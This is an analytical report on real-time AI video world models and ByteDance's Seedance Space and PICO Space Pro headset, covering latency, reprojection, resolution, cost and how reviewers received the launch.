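The rest of the saving comes from distillation, in which a fast student model learns to do in a few steps what a slow teacher does in many. One common version is distribution matching distillation, which *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) traces through a series of real-time systems. In *Streaming-AAA*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used it for a Tencent model that imitates the game *Genshin Impact*. During training, they add noise to the student's video and pass it to two other models. Both estimate a clean version of the video, one to fit the teacher's output and the other to fit the student's.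 The difference between the estimates shows which way to adjust the student.

Hu and colleagues' student model needs two denoising steps. Yuan and colleagues cut the number from 50 to three, and Lin and colleagues cut it to one. In the last stage of training, Lin and colleagues added a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated video from real video while the generator learns to produce video that the discriminator classifies as real. A single step still leaves some defects, and a defect can stay in the scene for a long time because the discriminator rewards continuity as well as realism.

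### Why errors build up

Small errors accumulate during a session partly because of how models are trained. The usual method, teacher forcing, gives the model real earlier frames, so it is never trained to continue from flawed ones. When Lin and colleagues used it for their adversarial training, the picture began to drift badly after a few frames. They switched to student forcing, which gives the model one real frame and then makes it continue from its own output, as it must in use.

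Long sessions need long training examples, which are scarce. Lin and colleagues say the average shot in most training collections lasts only eight seconds. In training, they had their model generate a minute of video, cut it into pieces of about ten seconds and used a discriminator to evaluate each piece separately. The model's output then kept its quality for a minute, while output from the three systems they compared it with, including their own slower diffusion model, deteriorated strongly after 20 to 30 seconds. The model still produced video at five minutes, but with artifacts.

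Yuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift: colours can shift, blur and noise can accumulate, and the video can jump back to an earlier scene once it runs longer than anything in training. To limit colour shifts, they always keep the opening frame in the history as a reference. To counter blur and noise, they damage earlier frames during training with wrong exposure, noise or blur, so that the model learns to recover.

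Hu and colleagues played their model for an hour without the picture collapsing, but its memory covers only the last 16 seconds. It stores the eight most recent frames and 22 compressed frames spaced out over that period. In their test, a scene was essentially unchanged when the camera turned away for eight seconds and came back. If a player looked away for a minute, the scene would no longer be in the model's memory.

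*World-T3* (2026) presents a different kind of memory, which stores what the model has generated in a set of extra parameters during the session. On a test of revisited places, it raised the similarity between the expected and generated views from 13.52 to 18.31 decibels. That means the typical pixel error fell from about 21% of the full brightness range to about 12%, which is still large for a place that is supposed to be the same. With this memory, the model runs at 20.6 fps and a resolution of 1280×704 on one Nvidia B200 chip.

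### What ByteDance has published

No known paper describes the reported model, but the closest is a June 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues. Their model has eight billion parameters and generates up to a minute of video, or 1,440 frames. On one Nvidia H100 chip, it generates 736×416 video at 24.8 fps with a latency of 0.16 seconds. At 1280×720, it needs eight of these chips to run at 24.2 fps, with a latency of 0.17 seconds.

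Lin and colleagues trained one version to follow a person's pose and another to explore a scene from a starting picture. The second takes the camera's position and direction as input, which a headset also tracks. So more than a year before Bloomberg's story, Seed had a model that head movements could in principle control. However, it generated a flat picture, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it could have difficulty keeping the subject and the scene consistent. They do not describe anything like Tim's request for a spoon.

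*FlowAct-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from a different ByteDance group called Intelligent Creation, describes a system that streams video of a human figure who responds to the user. It would be better for generating a livestream host than a world to walk through.

*Helios*, a March 2026 paper written jointly with Peking University, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that reaches 19.5 fps on one H100 and can generate minutes of video. Its two lead authors did the research as ByteDance interns. The frame rate is very close to the 20 fps Bloomberg's source gave, but this is probably a coincidence. The researchers built the model from Alibaba's Wan2.1, not Seedance, and it continues a video from text, pictures or earlier footage without taking a wearer's movements as input. The paper does show that people working at ByteDance could run a large model at about that speed six months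 before the story.

ByteDance Seed also keeps a page of selected papers. In mid-November 2026, none was about a real-time world model, and the newest was from 25 October. Their absence is weak evidence, since the page is only a selection and a company may keep the method behind an unreleased product secret. Seed released SeedRealtime in August, but that is a conversational model that watches, listens and speaks.

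### From a movement to a new picture

*Swerve, Don't Wait* (2026) divides the delay between a key press and its effect into three parts, which add up to

$$\text{delay} = \left(1-\frac{r}{K}\right)L + \frac{nL}{K} + \tau$$

Here the model generates video in segments that each play for $L$ seconds and take $K$ denoising steps. A key press arrives after $r$ of those steps. The first term is the playing time left in the segment on screen. The second is the time taken by the $n$ extra steps, if any, that the model needs to work the key press into the segment it is already generating. The third, $\tau$, is how far into the new video the effect first appears.

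Suppose a system runs at 24 fps in segments of 12 frames, so $L$ is half a second, and the user presses "left" when the next segment is half finished. If the model can't revise that segment, $n$ is zero and $\tau$ is the whole half second. The user waits 0.75 seconds in all, 0.25 for the current segment to end and 0.5 for the next one to play, even though the picture runs smoothly. *ABot World 0 5B LF* (2026), for example, runs at 16 fps on a desktop graphics card but has a latency of 1.2 seconds.

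Lin and colleagues shortened the wait by making their segments only four frames long. Their latency of 0.16 seconds is almost exactly the time the model takes to generate one segment. Four frames last 0.2 seconds at 20 fps, so to respond in 0.05 seconds, a model of this design would have to generate them four times faster than it shows them, or generate each frame separately.

If the 0.05 seconds is only the gap between images, the true latency could be longer. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a five-billion-parameter model that serves a game at 20 fps from one B200 chip. Each pass takes about 70 ms and yields two frames, or 35 ms per frame, which is within the paper's "50 ms budget of a 20 fps stream". An engineer could accurately describe this system as running at 20 fps with 50 ms per frame, even though it takes at least 70 ms to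 respond to anything.

The network adds its own delay. *Video = World + Event Stream* (2026), from Alibaba's Wan team, gives separate figures for model and network delay in Wan-Streamer v0.3, a model for live conversation with a video character. The model responds in about 200 ms, and the team allows another 350 ms for data to travel both ways, for a total of about 550 ms. A data centre near the wearer could shorten the network delay, but for the reported model, even a 50 ms network delay would use up all the time available.

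The reports do not say whether the 0.05-second delay includes time spent on the network. 箫雨 gives only a delay of about that length, and Constantin mentions it alongside cloud rendering without saying where the measurement starts or ends.

In *Generated Reality*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system close to what Bloomberg's sources described. A Meta Quest 3 headset sends the positions of the wearer's head and hands to a remote H100, which generates the view and streams it back. The system reaches 11 fps with a latency of 1.4 seconds, mostly from generating and decoding video in 12-frame segments. Eleven people tried to push a button, open a jar and turn a steering wheel in the generated world, and they succeeded 71% of the time. The success rate was 3% with a version that had no hand tracking and relied on a text instruction to complete the task.

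So people can do simple, slow tasks despite a long delay. But Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the picture deteriorates after a few seconds, and that their system lags far behind ordinary virtual reality in resolution, latency and stereoscopic display.

### When the wearer turns their head

If a headset's image arrives late when the head turns, the whole scene seems to swing along with the head before the image catches up. Our eyes automatically turn against the head's movement to keep the world still, and Aksoy and Beeler's *Developer Guide to ASW 2.0* describes this reflex as hypersensitive to rotation. Road to VR gives 20 ms as the commonly cited limit for most people's comfort, and Xie and colleagues treat any delay under 20 ms as imperceptible.

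When a wearer turns their head, the picture is out of place by the head's turning speed multiplied by the delay. At 100 degrees per second with a 50 ms delay, the error is 5 degrees, or 200 pixels on a display with 40 pixels per degree.

| Delay | Example | Error at 100° per second | Error in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | Comfort limit given by Road to VR | 2° | 80 |
| 50 ms | Bloomberg's source | 5° | 200 |
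| 160 ms | Lin and colleagues, on one chip | 16° | 640 |
| 198 ms | Hu and colleagues, end to end | 19.8° | 792 |
| 550 ms | Wan-Streamer v0.3, with its network allowance | 55° | 2,200 |

These are the errors when a new image first appears. At 20 fps, the image then stays on screen for another 50 ms, while a 90 Hz display refreshes every 11.1 ms. Unless the headset corrects the error, the image is 100 ms old and 10 degrees out of place just before the next one replaces it.

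### What reprojection can and cannot hide

Headsets can compensate for this delay with a technique called reprojection. Just before each refresh, the headset checks the direction of the wearer's head and shifts the latest image to match. If the head has turned 5 degrees to the left since the model received its position, the headset moves the picture 5 degrees to the right. The calculation needs so little computing power that the headset can do it without waiting for the data centre.

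This works well for pure rotation, as long as the generated picture extends beyond the edges of the view. When a wearer turns left, a new strip appears on the left side, and the model must have generated it in advance. Allowing for the 10 degrees mentioned above in every direction would expand a view of 100 by 100 degrees to 120 by 120, with 44% more area to generate.

Movement from place to place is harder to handle. When a wearer leans sideways, a nearby lamp post shifts a lot and a house across the street hardly shifts at all, so the headset needs the distance to everything in view. Aksoy and Beeler explain that games can supply a depth value for each pixel with almost no extra work, since the graphics chip calculates one anyway. A video model normally outputs only colours. ByteDance could estimate the depth with another model, but that takes time. Even with perfect depth, the headset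 has no image of whatever the lamp post was hiding.

Antonov's *Asynchronous Timewarp Examined* lists other failures from work on the Oculus Rift headset. Moving objects freeze between new images, so a passing cyclist seems to have a double outline. Reflections appear in the wrong place because they don't change with the viewer's position. A later Oculus technique estimates how objects are moving from the last two images and continues the movement, but this guess has to cover more time when images arrive less often.

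Antonov wants games to run at 90 fps and recommends reprojection to cover an occasional missed frame. A 20 fps stream on a 90 Hz display would need reprojection for 70 of every 90 refreshes. Because 90 is not a multiple of 20, some images would stay for four refreshes and others for five, and Antonov found that irregular repetition looks worse than a lower but regular rate. Google's *Asynchronous Reprojection* guide advises developers to maintain 60 fps in apps that track only rotation and 75 fps in those that also track position.

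The headset cannot hide the delay between an action and its result. If the wearer opens a door, the headset has no earlier image of the room behind it to shift. People may tolerate this delay more easily, as the people who pushed buttons in Xie and colleagues' study apparently did.

### Two eyes and a wide view

Resolution is a bigger obstacle than it looks from the published figures. If a headset shows each eye 100 by 100 degrees at 40 pixels per degree, the two images together contain 32 million pixels, while a 1280×720 picture contains fewer than one million. Stretched across the same 100 degrees, that picture would have about 13 pixels per degree, a third of the headset's resolution.

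ByteDance could generate a smaller picture and enlarge it instead of generating every pixel. Mandal and colleagues do this in their method for 4K stereoscopic 360-degree video because current models cannot directly generate such video at the necessary resolution, which they attribute to a lack of training data. Some methods work around the shortage by using a diffusion model to fill in the missing parts of a stereoscopic pair, but any such step takes up some of the 50 ms if the world is live.

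### Why a finished film avoids the problem

A model doesn't need this speed to make a 180-degree film. It could take an hour, because the finished film already contains the whole picture and the headset selects the part in view at each refresh.

A live system could borrow part of this approach. If the model generated the entire half-sphere 20 times a second, the headset could handle head turns locally, and the delay would affect only walking and actions. That would make the cloud plan Bloomberg reported much more practical. But the model would have to generate more than three times as much picture as a 100-degree view contains, and most of it would be outside the wearer's view at any moment. No report says whether ByteDance chose this design.

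### The cost of one stream per user

A provider can't queue live streams the way it can queue clips, so it needs enough chips for its busiest hour. None of the reports states a cost per user for ByteDance's model, but published research gives some idea of the hardware required.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues and *WorldPlay* (2025) each used eight data-centre chips to generate a single 720p stream at 24 fps. In October 2026, *World-T3* needed one chip for almost the same resolution at 20.6 fps. The newer chip accounts for part of the reduction. Yuan and colleagues cite another model that runs at 11 fps on a B200 and 6.7 fps on an H100, which suggests the B200 is about 1.6 times as fast for this work. Better methods and differences between the models must account for most of the rest.

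Cheaper hardware can generate video in real time at lower quality. *Vidu S1* (2026) reports up to 42 fps at 540p on consumer graphics chips, for video of a character that the user directs by voice. Generating a second view for the other eye and a wider field of view would take more computing power, which would raise the hardware cost again.

If each user needed one data-centre chip, serving just 1% of the two million users that PICO said it had gained over ten years would take 20,000 chips if they were all online at the same time. Livestreams, one of the uses that Bloomberg's sources mentioned, would cost less per viewer because one person could control a world while thousands watched the same stream.

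## Seedance Space: what ByteDance released on 2 December

Seedance Space avoids most of these problems because it makes finished films. ByteDance presented the model in Beijing on 2 December at the launch of the PICO Space Pro, which went on sale the same afternoon.

ByteDance's Seed team built Seedance Space on top of Seedance 2.5, according to PICO's product page, which Lignel summarises. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) explains that users can extend Seedance 2.5's 30-second clips in several rounds to make a video of a few minutes. Lignel notes that ByteDance has published no technical report, maximum clip length or frame rate for Seedance Space. If the 30-second limit also applies to it, a 20-minute film needs at least 40 generations, plus any the director discards.

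### What "16K-class" could mean

PICO describes the centre of the picture as "16K-class", and the launch text that IT168 published describes it as "about 16K equivalent". A 16K picture is normally about 16,000 pixels wide, but each of the headset's two screens is 3,840 pixels wide, so the figure can't describe what the wearer sees at any one moment.

"16K-class" probably describes pixel density. A picture 16,000 pixels wide that wrapped all the way around the viewer would have about 44 pixels per degree (16,000 ÷ 360). PICO's developer page gives the headset's own density as 40 pixels per degree, rising to 45 at the centre of the view. The film would then be about as sharp as the screen can show when the wearer looks straight ahead. PICO has not explained the figure this way.

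爱范儿's *「豆包版 Vision Pro」发布，能超越苹果吗？* (2026) offers another explanation, that each eye gets up to 8K and the two together make 16K. This is also plausible, because the launch text elsewhere calls the two 4K screens an 8K display. The two readings are close, since an 8K picture is 7,680 pixels wide, which over 180 degrees comes to about 43 pixels per degree. But the density reading is a little more likely, because PICO limits the claim to the centre. It would have no reason to do so if each eye had 8K spread evenly over the half-sphere, since the film would then be equally sharp everywhere along the horizon.

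The product page attributes the sharpness to a projection called FW-EAC, which Lignel describes as forward-weighted. A video frame is a flat rectangle, so the software has to flatten the half-sphere to fit it. The usual layout wastes many pixels because it uses as many on a small circle near the top of the view as on the whole horizon. In VR video, EAC normally stands for equi-angular cubemap, a layout that projects the view onto the faces of a cube and gives equal angles roughly equal numbers of pixels. PICO's version presumably starts from this layout and moves pixels from the sides to the front.

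PICO has not published the formula, but the trade-off is simple. If $\rho(\theta)$ is the number of pixels per degree at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the width of the picture in pixels is

$$W = \int_{-90^\circ}^{90^\circ} \rho(\theta)\, d\theta$$

At an even 45 pixels per degree across 180 degrees, each eye's picture would be 8,100 pixels wide. Suppose PICO kept 45 in the central 60 degrees and used 15, a figure made up for this example, in the other 120. The width would fall to 2,700 + 1,800 = 4,500 pixels. With the same saving vertically, each picture would have about 20 million pixels instead of 66 million, which shows why a company would want such a projection. An ordinary 4K frame has only about 8 million pixels, and Seedance Space has to make two pictures.

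However, the film gets blurrier toward the sides. Lignel writes that the projection concentrates detail where the viewer is looking, but this is true only if the viewer looks where the film-maker expected. The headset tracks the viewer's eyes and sharpens the part of the display they are looking at, according to 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026), but it can't restore detail missing from the film.

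The film also ends 90 degrees to each side of straight ahead. The headset's horizontal field of view is 105 degrees, so a wearer facing forward sees 52.5 degrees to each side and can turn their head 37.5 degrees before the edge comes into view. A wearer who turned 90 degrees to the left would see film in the right half of the view and nothing in the left.

A picture enlarged from a lower resolution would also have the advertised number of pixels, so neither reading of "16K" shows how much of the detail the model generates itself. The word "equivalent" in the launch text could cover such a picture.

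### How people make films with it

Most users will meet the model through PICO Story, an app for the headset. The user chooses a template and describes the characters, setting and plot aloud, and the app generates a 180-degree stereoscopic video, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the headset. *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026), also from 凤凰网科技, quotes PICO's more ambitious slogan for the app, which is that users can generate a scene and walk straight into it.

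Bloomberg's sources listed voice control among the reported model's features. In PICO Story, the user speaks a prompt before the film is generated. The prompt can ask for a walk down a street that turns left at the corner, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that a wearer can change the route during the walk.

The app can also start from existing video and photographs. The product page shows users making a new scene from real footage. Users can also remake an old film as immersive video in a single step and place themselves beside its stars. Lignel notes that PICO has not explained how it licensed that last feature. 钛媒体 reports that the presenters made an immersive video from an old photograph.

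Most of an "immersive version" of a classic film made this way would be new material. A shot through a lens with a 50-degree view covers less than a third of the width of a 180-degree picture, so the model has to generate everything to the left and right of the frame, and much of what is above and below it. It also has to generate the view for the second eye.

The headset has a separate function that turns flat video into 3D in real time. According to the launch text, the video needs no advance conversion or cloud upload. The function adds depth to existing video but gives the wearer no control over what happens in it, so it is no closer to a world model than Seedance Space is.

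PICO Story Studio is computer software for professional film-makers. According to 凤凰网科技, they can use it to manage material, generate several segments, edit and join them, and preview the result in the headset. The joining function suggests that creators assemble longer films from short clips, as they do with the ordinary Seedance. Production teams can share a workspace in the Studio, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026).

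PICO released PICO CLI, a command-line tool that connects a coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, to PICO's documentation and development kits. A developer describes an app, the agent writes the code and builds the 3D scenes, and the developer can test the result in an emulator on a computer, without a headset. 智东西 reports that users can make 3D models, small games and immersive scenes from a single sentence.

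An app made with PICO CLI can be fully interactive, but the interaction comes from ordinary program code running on stored 3D objects. A door opens, for example, because the agent wrote code to open it. PICO's developer page lists twelve supported agents but no interface to Seedance Space. The launch therefore included one tool that generates video and another that generates interactive scenes, and their abilities are easy to confuse.

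### The headset

The part of the Space Pro worn on the head weighs 264 grams and holds the screens, lenses, cameras and speakers. The processors, storage and battery are in a separate box that fits in a pocket. A 4.2 mm thick cable connects the two and carries 100 gigabits a second, enough to send the images for both eyes and the data from 13 sensors at the same time.

The box contains a Qualcomm Snapdragon processor, which runs the system and graphics, and PICO's own Luna chip, which handles the sensors. PICO says the Snapdragon has 2.33 times the CPU performance and 2.27 times the GPU performance of Qualcomm's XR2 Gen 2, slightly more than the doubling reported before the launch.

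The launch publicity includes a figure of 10 milliseconds, which some reports describe only as the system's latency or operating delay. 爱范儿 explains that it is the time between the headset's cameras capturing the real room and the screens showing it. That picture comes straight from the cameras, so no model has to generate it and it never leaves the device. The figure is impressive for seeing the room through a headset, but it can't be compared with the 0.05 seconds that Bloomberg's source gave for a generated world.

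The launch text, 智东西 and 钛媒体 all describe the headset's focusing lens as part of the cameras that film the real room, in which case it would not improve a Seedance Space film. 爱范儿 instead says the lenses refocus the virtual picture as the eyes move between near and far objects. That would be valuable for stereoscopic film, because ordinary headsets keep the picture at one focal distance even when an object seems close, and the mismatch strains some people's eyes.

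Lignel notes that ByteDance has not said whether the model runs in the headset, in the box or on ByteDance's own servers. The servers are by far the most likely. The box has 16 GB of memory for everything it does, but a model with 14 billion parameters, like the one Yuan and colleagues built, takes up 28 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter. ByteDance has not published the size of Seedance 2.5, but a leading video model is unlikely to fit in the box's memory.

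### Price and availability

The headset costs 15,999 yuan with 256 GB of storage. For the first five days, PICO offered that version for 13,499 yuan, limited to 1,000 units a day. TechNode lists the 512 GB version at 17,499 yuan, with an introductory price of 14,999. Hayden (2026), in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*, adds an enterprise edition at 25,000 or 26,000 yuan, depending on storage, and converts the basic list price to about $2,400.

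PICO sells the Space Pro only in China for now and plans to release it abroad in 2027. Hayden says it is unclear which regions will get it. Hayden's list of PICO's usual markets includes parts of Europe and Asia but not the United States. Prices abroad may differ, since Chinese prices include value-added tax.

Seedance Space is even harder to access without the headset. Lignel found no announcement of an API, which would let other companies' software call the model, and no price for generating a video in PICO Story or Story Studio. The launch coverage also does not mention access through Jimeng, ByteDance's app for making images and videos.

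One report, *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* (李, 2026), mentions a cooperation on copyright between Seedance Space and Volcano Ark, the platform on which ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, offers AI models to businesses. The sentence mentioning it gives no details. Volcano Ark may be supplying licensed characters or checking what users upload, but the sentence does not say that Volcano Ark's customers can use Seedance Space.

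Access to Seedance Space might follow the pattern of its base model, Seedance 2.5. ByteDance let 20 film studios and directors try the 4K version of that model on 22 October and opened its API to everyone on 16 November, according to 文娱价值官's *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* (2026). A similar interval would put a Seedance Space API in late December. But ByteDance has a reason to wait, because anyone who wants to make these films currently has to buy a PICO headset. It may also have other priorities, since TechNode reported on 1 December that the company planned to release Seedance 3.0 later that month.

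### The films

PICO promised more than 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of immersive video on the first day and at least another hour every day after that, which would double the collection in about 50 days. If the model makes 30 seconds at a time, the first day's video would take at least 6,000 separate generations. 爱范儿 reports that user-made films will add to the collection.

Fifty hours is a lot for a format that has always been short of material, though it is little compared with a streaming service's library. PICO probably doesn't expect most owners to generate their own films with the model. If it did, it would have less need to make an hour a day for them.

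The clearest examples are short dramas that began as AI-generated series for phones, including 万妖图录, about a fantasy world of monsters. 差评's *真正把头戴设备玩明白的，可能是字节旗下的PICO…* (2026) describes how PICO brought in the series' creators, who revised the artwork, camera style and scripts to turn the vertical phone video into a half-sphere. Scripts and camera work have to change because a phone drama can cut quickly between close-ups, whereas a viewer surrounded by the picture needs time to find the speaker. The one-step conversion in PICO Story is likely to give a rougher result than this process.

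Some of the best-known titles at the launch are poor evidence of what Seedance Space can do. Lignel's account of the launch content includes a *Three-Body* project and the BBC's *Planet Earth III*, but the launch text lists both after the words "apart from generated immersive video". It describes the *Three-Body* project, 三体·二向箔危机, as a co-production with the company Three-Body Universe, directed by Lu Beike, and *Planet Earth III* as an enhanced way of watching the existing series. Lu knows ByteDance's tools and took part in a November broadcast about using Seedance in television drama, so the *Three-Body* film may contain some generated shots, though PICO has not said so.

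*Black Mirror* is another uncertain case. 凤凰网科技 reports that PICO will turn the series into VR, and 爱范儿 lists a "spatial version". The launch text describes an experience with interactive play, part of a VR game partnership with the distributor Banijay Rights. That description best fits a game made with ordinary tools. If it is one, the most interactive title PICO announced would not use its video model.

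PICO promoted generated films at the launch, but it stressed that it had filmed all of the headset's own backgrounds with cameras to keep them as realistic as possible, 爱范儿 reports. These backgrounds are landscapes that a wearer can switch on to replace the room. They can stay in view for hours, perhaps while the wearer works, so small flaws that would pass in a drama become distracting.

### One-fifteenth of the cost

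The presenters said that a 20-minute film made with Seedance Space costs one-fifteenth as much and takes one-fifth as long as one made with conventional shooting and computer graphics.

ByteDance gave no breakdown, and the result depends heavily on the film chosen for comparison. Shooting actors in stereoscopic 180-degree video and then adding monsters is about as expensive as this format gets, because effects artists have to make every creature match in both eyes and fill a very wide view. Recording a concert with a VR180 camera costs far less, so generating one would save much less. The ratio could also leave out scriptwriters, discarded generations or the market price of ByteDance's own chips. It is unclear whether the ratio comes from a finished film or an estimate.

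The two fractions are reasonably consistent. If the cost falls to a fifteenth and the time to a fifth, spending per week falls to a third, which is what one might expect from a smaller crew that no longer needs a set or cameras. People also still seem to do most of the work. A production that shrinks from ten weeks to two still takes weeks to make 20 minutes of film, and most of that time must go on writing, choosing between takes and editing. The claim is therefore not a useful measure of how fast the model generates video.

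钛媒体 also questions whether cheaper production will be enough to attract creators. PICO spent heavily on rights and subsidies in earlier years without building a lasting supply of films, and at this launch it did not explain how it would share revenue with filmmakers.

### The claim to be first

ByteDance called Seedance Space the world's first model for generating immersive video. This claim is hard to defend if taken broadly. *A Camera-Native Stereo VR180 Dataset* mentions that researchers had already collected almost 400,000 captioned clips to train models that generate stereoscopic video. Mandal and colleagues describe a method for 4K stereoscopic video that covers all 360 degrees, twice the width of ByteDance's format. Zhang and colleagues have streamed a generated character to a headset with a separate picture for each eye.

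DoNews' *PICO 发布全新 MR 旗舰产品 PICO Space Pro，构建全新空间智能体验* makes a narrower version of the claim, calling the model the first for 180-degree 3D immersive video. The 360-degree system and the streamed character don't contradict this, since neither produces that format. A generator trained on VR180 clips would produce that format, and such clips are available to researchers. PICO and ByteDance published no comparison with earlier work, so this claim remains unproven.

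The claim may be true of products, since PICO may well be the first headset maker to sell a device together with its own model for making films in this format. That would be a commercial achievement even if a university laboratory had developed the technique earlier, though a smaller one than inventing it.

### Compared with the reported model

爱范儿 writes that the Space Pro does carry a new "world model", as leaked earlier in the year, and identifies it as Seedance Space. Calling it a world model is defensible in the loose sense of the term, but the article describes a generator of 180-degree video and mentions nothing that a viewer can control. Road to VR's *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google’s Genie* had compared the reported model to a system that generates interactive environments in real time.

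| Feature | The reported model | Seedance Space | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance base | Built on Seedance | Built on Seedance 2.5 | Met |
| Pico | Meant for Pico headsets | Released with the PICO Space Pro | Met |
| Response to voice or movement | The world changes as the wearer speaks or moves | The user speaks before generation; turning the head shows another part of a finished film | Not met |
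| Frame rate | 20 fps, generated live | No figure | Undisclosed |
| Delay | About 0.05 seconds | No figure | Undisclosed |
| Where generation runs | In the cloud | No statement | Undisclosed |
| Use in short dramas | Interactive worlds | 180-degree films | Met, without the interaction |
| Use in livestreams and games | Interactive worlds | Nothing announced for this model | Not met |

The rows that ByteDance met are the least informative. Seedance is its main family of video models and PICO is its only headset maker, so almost any video generator it made for a headset would meet the first two rows. Seedance Space differs most clearly from the reported model in the row on response to voice or movement, the feature that made the reported model a world model.

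The three undisclosed rows leave some room for doubt, but probably not much. A frame rate for the films would not help, because a model can spend an hour generating a film that plays at 60 fps. We would need to know how fast the model generates new images while somebody is using it. At the launch, ByteDance advertised the 10-millisecond camera view and a lens that focuses in one millisecond. If Seedance Space could generate a world that responded to the wearer in 50 milliseconds, that would have been the most remarkable figure of the day, and the company would have had every reason to announce it.

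The two could still be related. ByteDance may have planned an interactive model, found that it wasn't ready and released the part that makes films. Or it may have developed Seedance Space separately and kept the interactive model for later. Bloomberg's sources may also have confused a "spatial video" project for Pico with a world model elsewhere in Seed. The precise figures for frame rate and delay count against this last explanation, because they make sense only for a live system. The launch provides little evidence for choosing between the first two.

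### What PICO's head said

Li Xiaokai, who took over PICO from its founder Zhou Hongwei in July 2026, spoke to groups of journalists after the launch. Describing the headset's purpose, he said users would go from watching a story from outside to walking in and interacting with it, and that AI and people would work together in the same physical space, 钛媒体 reports.

A world model would let people walk in and interact, which is more than a viewer can do in a Seedance Space film. But Li could have been thinking of the *Black Mirror* project, the reconstructed concerts that a wearer can walk around in, or the small apps that people make with PICO CLI. 钛媒体 quotes the remark soon after recalling the figures of 20 fps and 0.05 seconds and presents it as part of ByteDance's move toward world models, but the article does not quote Li making that connection.

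According to 智东西, Li summed up the industry's problems as five Cs, three of them content and the other two comfort and cost. Li said PICO had worked closely with ByteDance's Seed researchers so that people could create 3D content by describing it, and also mentioned the integration of Doubao.

Li is not known to have mentioned real-time world generation at the launch, or the model that Tim demonstrated in October. Li did tell the same journalists that ByteDance was doing early research on AI glasses, so a general reluctance to discuss unfinished products would not fully explain the apparent omission.

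## How testers and commentators received the launch

Reporters tried the PICO Space Pro within hours of the launch and mostly liked it. They wrote a lot about its weight, screens and cameras, but very little about making films with Seedance Space. As of 6 December, no outside tester is known to have published how long the model takes to generate a video, how often it goes wrong or how long the videos last.

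### People who used the headset

智东西's reporter tried a working Space Pro headset in the exhibition area after the presentation. The reporter had used Apple's Vision Pro before and found the Space Pro clearly lighter and more comfortable, with a wider view and sharper text. The reporter also found the delay almost imperceptible, though this test of the headset and its cameras didn't measure how fast a model can generate anything.

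The article is headlined as a test of generating a 3D world from one sentence, which could mean either PICO Story, for immersive video, or the coding tools for 3D apps, games and scenes. The impressions the reporter lists from the exhibition area cover neither. The headset was a demonstration unit at PICO's own event, so the company presumably chose what was on it.

差评 published a longer test with some measurements. Its staff weighed the headset at 264 grams, as advertised, and put pressure sensors at four points on the forehead and cheeks. The pressure at one point under a Vision Pro reached about 40 (差评 gives no unit), while most readings under the Space Pro were in the teens or single digits. The Space Pro also pressed somewhat less on the forehead than Meta's Quest 3 and the PICO 4 Ultra. 差评 doesn't say how many people wore the sensors or how tightly they fastened the straps, which would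 both affect the result.

The testers could read a verification code on a phone without taking the headset off, which they could not do with earlier mixed-reality headsets. They also found that the fine grid visible between pixels on older headsets had practically disappeared.

差评 comes closest to a published judgement of generated video in this format. The writer said watching the 180-degree version of the fantasy drama 万妖图录 was a bit like sitting in the scene, and much more direct than a phone screen when characters and effects filled the view. This is encouraging about depth and scale, but the series' creators had reworked it for the format and PICO had picked it for the launch, so it is a poor guide to what an owner would get from a first prompt. The writer doesn't mention flicker, mismatches between the two eyes' images or blur toward the sides, and may not have been looking for them.

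The testers also found Seedance Space inside the Story app. They explain what it does but don't report a prompt, waiting time, clip length or any errors, and it is unclear whether anyone at 差评 generated a video. The creation 差评 documents best is an app that a colleague made from a few sentences, using PICO CLI and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The app shows stored information about whatever person or object the wearer looks at.

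差评 doesn't say where it got its headset. Its article is timestamped midnight on launch night, only hours after sales began, which would have left hardly any time to buy and test one. PICO probably supplied the headset in advance, as manufacturers often do for reviewers.

爱范儿 attributes its description of Seedance Space to PICO. It is similarly careful about the headset's promised ability to keep many windows open without slowing the view of the room, calling this very attractive as a promise. It does praise one practical detail, that wearers can push the headset up onto their foreheads like sunglasses to take a drink or talk to somebody.

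Even a tester who had used Seedance Space for an afternoon would have learned little about its reliability. If one video in ten had a serious fault, such as a face whose depth looks wrong, a tester who made three videos would have a 73% chance of seeing no fault ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$), and would need to make 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Comfort over a longer session

In *Pico unveils the Space Pro*, the virtual-reality blogger Skarredghost (2026) relays a hands-on report by VR AR World that found the headset very comfortable for more than an hour, with no pressure on the head. PICO cites a test by the certification company SGS that found it comfortable for over two hours. Skarredghost says current headsets start to hurt after about 50 minutes, so either result would be an improvement.

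The battery lasts two to two and a half hours in typical use, so unless the wearer plugs it in, it should run out at about the time the headset becomes uncomfortable. The separate box adds 390 grams, bringing the total to 654 grams without the cable. 差评 points out that the box can sit on a table during a film or in a waist pouch when the wearer walks around.

These tests concern pressure and weight. ITBear's *PICO发布Space Pro，Seedance降低VR内容生成门槛* links the two-hour figure to studies of head shape and pressure tolerance involving about a thousand people. Nausea is a separate problem, because a generated film could make a viewer sick even in a comfortable headset, for example by moving the camera quickly while the viewer sits still. Nobody is known to have reported watching Seedance Space films long enough to judge this.

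### What the specialists treated as the news

The virtual-reality press focused on the headset. Skarredghost watched the launch by livestream and called the specifications amazing for a standalone headset in 2026. It praised the resolution, field of view and weight, but called the 90 Hz refresh rate "good but not stellar". The main drawback was that buyers outside China would have to wait until 2027.

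Hayden, writing for Road to VR, described the Space Pro as Pico's most advanced and most expensive headset, and compared its price with that of Vision Pro, which starts at $3,700, and Samsung's Galaxy XR, at $1,800. Hayden's doubts were about prices and availability abroad. The hardware was little surprise by then, because photographs had leaked through Japanese regulatory filings in October and through a design award show. TechNode mentioned the headset and its separate computing unit in its headline.

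Outlets that cover AI led with the model instead. Lignel writes for Camera Not Found, a site about AI video, and 凤凰网科技 ran a short item on Seedance Space alone. Both relied on what ByteDance and PICO had published. Headset reviewers are best equipped to notice when the two eyes' images disagree, but none is known to have tested the model for that.

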